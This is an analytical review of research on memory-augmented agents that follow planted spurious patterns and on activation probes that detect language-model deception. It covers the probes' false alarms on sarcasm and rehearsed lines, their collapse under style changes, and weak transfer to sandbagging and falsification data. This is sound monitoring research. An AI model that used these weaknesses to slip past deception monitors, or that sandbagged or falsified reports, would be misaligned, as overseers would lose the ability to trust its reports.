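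A pattern is harder to check when nobody recorded the common cause, such as a user's unstated preference. The researchers then use a measurable stand-in. A pattern is also harder to check if it comes from the rule for storing records. In the collection of films, for example, requiring at least 100 reviews created a link between horror and quality.

The researchers planted patterns of all three kinds in agents' memories. These are the results for household chores with the language model Qwen3.6-27B and four memory systems. The last three columns give the "spurious reasoning ratio", which measures how often the agent relied on the planted pattern:

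| Memory system | Accuracy on the original tasks | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Memory made the agent better at its chores and much more likely to follow a planted coincidence. According to the paper, this is because all these systems retrieve records by association, so a system that is good at finding relevant records is also good at finding misleading ones. In further tests, a single misleading record affected decisions several steps later, although accuracy sometimes partly recovered.

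An agent without a memory never had access to the planted records, which makes the comparison with it less striking. The experiment is good evidence that agents act on coincidences in their records, but it doesn't measure how often such coincidences would arise in ordinary use.

The paper also proposes a fix called CAMEL. It represents each record as a vector and subtracts the average vector of the records written in the same situation, leaving what is specific to that record. It also ranks records lower if their relevance depends on features that vary mainly between situations. With G-Memory and a different language model, Llama 4, CAMEL lowered the three ratios for household chores from 41.9%, 57.6% and 34.2% to 22.9%, 38.3% and 15.8%. Accuracy on the original tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0%.

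### Training a probe

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. To train a deception probe, researchers run the model on examples labelled "honest" or "deceptive" and record the activations of one layer, either at the end of the response or averaged over all of it. A classifier then learns weights w and a constant b for

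P(deceptive | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations. The language model itself doesn't change. A probe is therefore a learned recogniser whose input happens to be another model's internal state, and the event it should report is deception.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained its main probe on 1,200 examples. In the largest model it tested, h has 5,376 numbers. When there are more numbers than examples, many sets of weights would fit the training data, and some respond to things that merely accompany deception.

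Researchers usually make examples by writing one system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) that asks for honest answers and another that asks for false ones. Every "deceptive" example then contains an instruction to deceive, and often a fictional role, so a probe could learn to detect these instead of deception. The label may also record something other than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some probes presented as deception detectors effectively learn from labels for lying.

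### False alarms on jokes and rehearsed lines

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, wrote test cases that resemble deception but involve no attempt to mislead anyone. They used two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on the language model Llama-3.3-70B. One had learned from instructions to state facts truthfully or falsely, and the other from role-play in which a character had a reason to lie. Every test response was honest in context, so every alarm was false:

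| Test | Instruction-trained probe | Role-play-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", counterfactual statements, reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

In the recital test, the model plays a student in a rehearsal and repeats a line about a grandmother's surgery. Reciting the line isn't deceptive, but the probes flagged nearly all such responses. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception rather than to an intent to deceive.

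Translations and paraphrases repeat a character's lies too, yet they set off far fewer alarms than recitals, so the false content alone can't explain the recital result. The acting role probably contributed. The rate for aliens may be low because many of the alien's answers were true, which would make this test easier than the one with the peasant. In the example that the paper prints, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country on Earth, while the peasant's printed answer is about evil spirits.

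The tests were somewhat unfair to the instruction-trained probe because they averaged its score over whole responses, while it had been trained on unfinished statements. The results also cover only two probes on one language model, and Gupta and colleagues warn that they may not apply to others.

Such errors would still matter in practice. If 1% of responses were sarcastic or recited and a probe flagged 90% of those, it would raise 9,000 false alarms per million responses, plus any on ordinary text.

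### Pirates, poets and the choice of layer

Kumar tested how a change of style affects probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes were trained on honest and deliberately false answers to factual questions, written in neutral language. They had an AUC of at least 0.998 on held-out examples of the same kind.

He then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet, a robot and a child, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The average AUC over the eight styles was:

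| Model size (billions of parameters) | 1 | 4 | 12 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

The probe did no better than guessing on the largest model. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their activations more.

He then added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested on the four unseen styles. The AUC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Sarcasm was still the hardest style, at 0.937 and 0.932. He concludes that the failure came entirely from narrow training data.

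For the largest model, that conclusion is too strong, because the second experiment also used a different layer:

| Probe on the 27-billion model | AUC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Layer 27, neutral training | 0.485 |
| Layer 34, neutral training | 0.921 |
| Layer 34, four styles added | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement came with the change of layer. The added styles contributed about 0.06, which removes most of the remaining ranking errors. Adding four styles but keeping the original layer might therefore give a much smaller recovery than the headline figures suggest. However, Kumar selected the new layer while training with the added styles, so varied data may have helped indirectly by showing which layer to use.

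### The instruction to deceive

Language models don't always manage to lie when told to. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. He compared the probe's AUC on these examples with its AUC on successful lies:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Successful lies | Correct answers despite the instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
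| 27 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe did equally well on both, so it was not detecting false answers. It was probably detecting a trace of the instruction in the activations, since the instruction was part of the text the model had processed. The vocabulary of the answers alone does not explain the result, because a classifier that used only their words had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.56.

This could be useful for finding out whether a model is operating under an instruction to deceive, but it is less useful if a model might deceive without one, since the trace would then be missing. Like the chest drain in the X-rays, the instruction would be a reliable sign in cases that someone has already identified. Kumar thinks the equal scores favour the explanation that the probe detects the instruction, but doesn't rule out that it detects an intention to deceive, which could be present even when the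 answer turns out to be correct. To separate the two, researchers would need examples of deception that no system prompt had asked for.

### From one kind of deception to another

Kumar also trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on others. One dataset contained instructed false answers and another contained role-play. The third came from MASK, a benchmark in which a model's answer contradicts the belief it shows elsewhere. For the 27-billion model, the AUCs were:

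| Trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With an AUC of 0.15, the probe usually gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the six transfers in this table average 0.42, while a later analysis in the same paper gives 0.60 for what should be the same average. Both are far below the near-perfect scores on familiar data. Using the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't help on average.

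*Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that earlier probes mostly learned from narrow kinds of deception, and that a model may represent different kinds differently. If so, a probe needs either more varied examples or a way to find what the kinds have in common.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried the second approach on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to activations from role-play and kept the first 100 directions. For each direction, a language model examined the eight examples at either end, described the contrast between them and rated how well it would carry over to other settings. They used the 19 directions with the highest rating in two separate runs as the input for a new probe.

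| Test set | Ordinary probe | Probe on the 19 directions | Best directions, chosen with labels from the test set's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper bound, because it required labelled examples of the new kind of deception. It shows that the role-play data contained directions that also worked on the new kind, but ordinary training gave too much weight to other directions. When Yoo and Skapars chose the directions that the ordinary probe weighted most heavily, transfer did not improve. On a third test set, the ordinary probe already had an AUC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

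The gain on insider trading is large, and the method needed no examples from the new setting. But the gain on sandbagging is small, and the experiment used only one language model and one source of training data. Yoo and Skapars also did not intervene on the selected directions to test whether they carried the contrasts that the language model described.

### Probes trained on a handful of examples

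Real examples of a model deceiving its users may be rare, while examples of honest behaviour are plentiful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) therefore tests probes trained with one to ten positive examples to detect either spam emails or dishonest answers from MASK.

The researchers compared training probes on as few negative examples as positive ones with training them on many negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. With many negatives, the average AUC of the five best kinds of probe was 0.045 higher for spam and 0.055 higher for honesty. The hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for honesty. Adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real positive examples, but adding ten or twenty times as many examples made the probes worse. The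 researchers suspect that the probes began to detect the language model's writing style, which would be another spurious cue.

The word "reliable" in the title applies mainly to new examples from the same source. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages, the advantage of many negatives nearly disappeared. Using many negatives raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered the hit rate by 3.1 points. They also note that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so a probe that detects it may not detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

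### Whether the results conflict

The results look contradictory only if we ignore what changed between training and testing:

| Work | Change between training and testing | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | honest responses that resemble deception | false alarm rate |
| Kumar | style, or the kind of deception | AUC |
| Yoo and Skapars | the kind of deception | AUC |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | mostly none; emails to text messages in one test | AUC and hit rate at a 1% false alarm rate |

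A probe trained on three examples of one kind of deception can learn to recognise that kind and still fail on another. Both papers on transfer between kinds of deception report that what a probe learns from ordinary training carries over unevenly, and Yoo and Skapars offer a partial remedy.

The results for sarcasm are harder to reconcile. Kumar's improved probes had an AUC of about 0.93 on sarcastic answers, while the probes that Gupta and colleagues tested raised false alarms on at least 87% of them. The probes and language models were different, but even one probe could produce both results. Kumar compared sarcastic honest answers with sarcastic deceptive ones. Suppose sarcasm raises every score, so that the honest answers get 0.8 and the deceptive ones 0.9. The ranking is right, so the AUC is a perfect 1.0, but a probe with a threshold of 0.5 flags every honest answer. An AUC calculated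 separately for each style cannot reveal this problem. Neither added styles nor selected directions have yet been tested on the rehearsed lines and joking falsehoods that set off the original probes.

A probe with a high AUC can also have a low hit rate on data without such lookalikes. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified information on records of an agent's work and reported an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the records with falsification. At 1%, it detected only 18.9%. These false alarm rates are per turn, so if errors on different turns were independent, an honest 20-turn task would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold.
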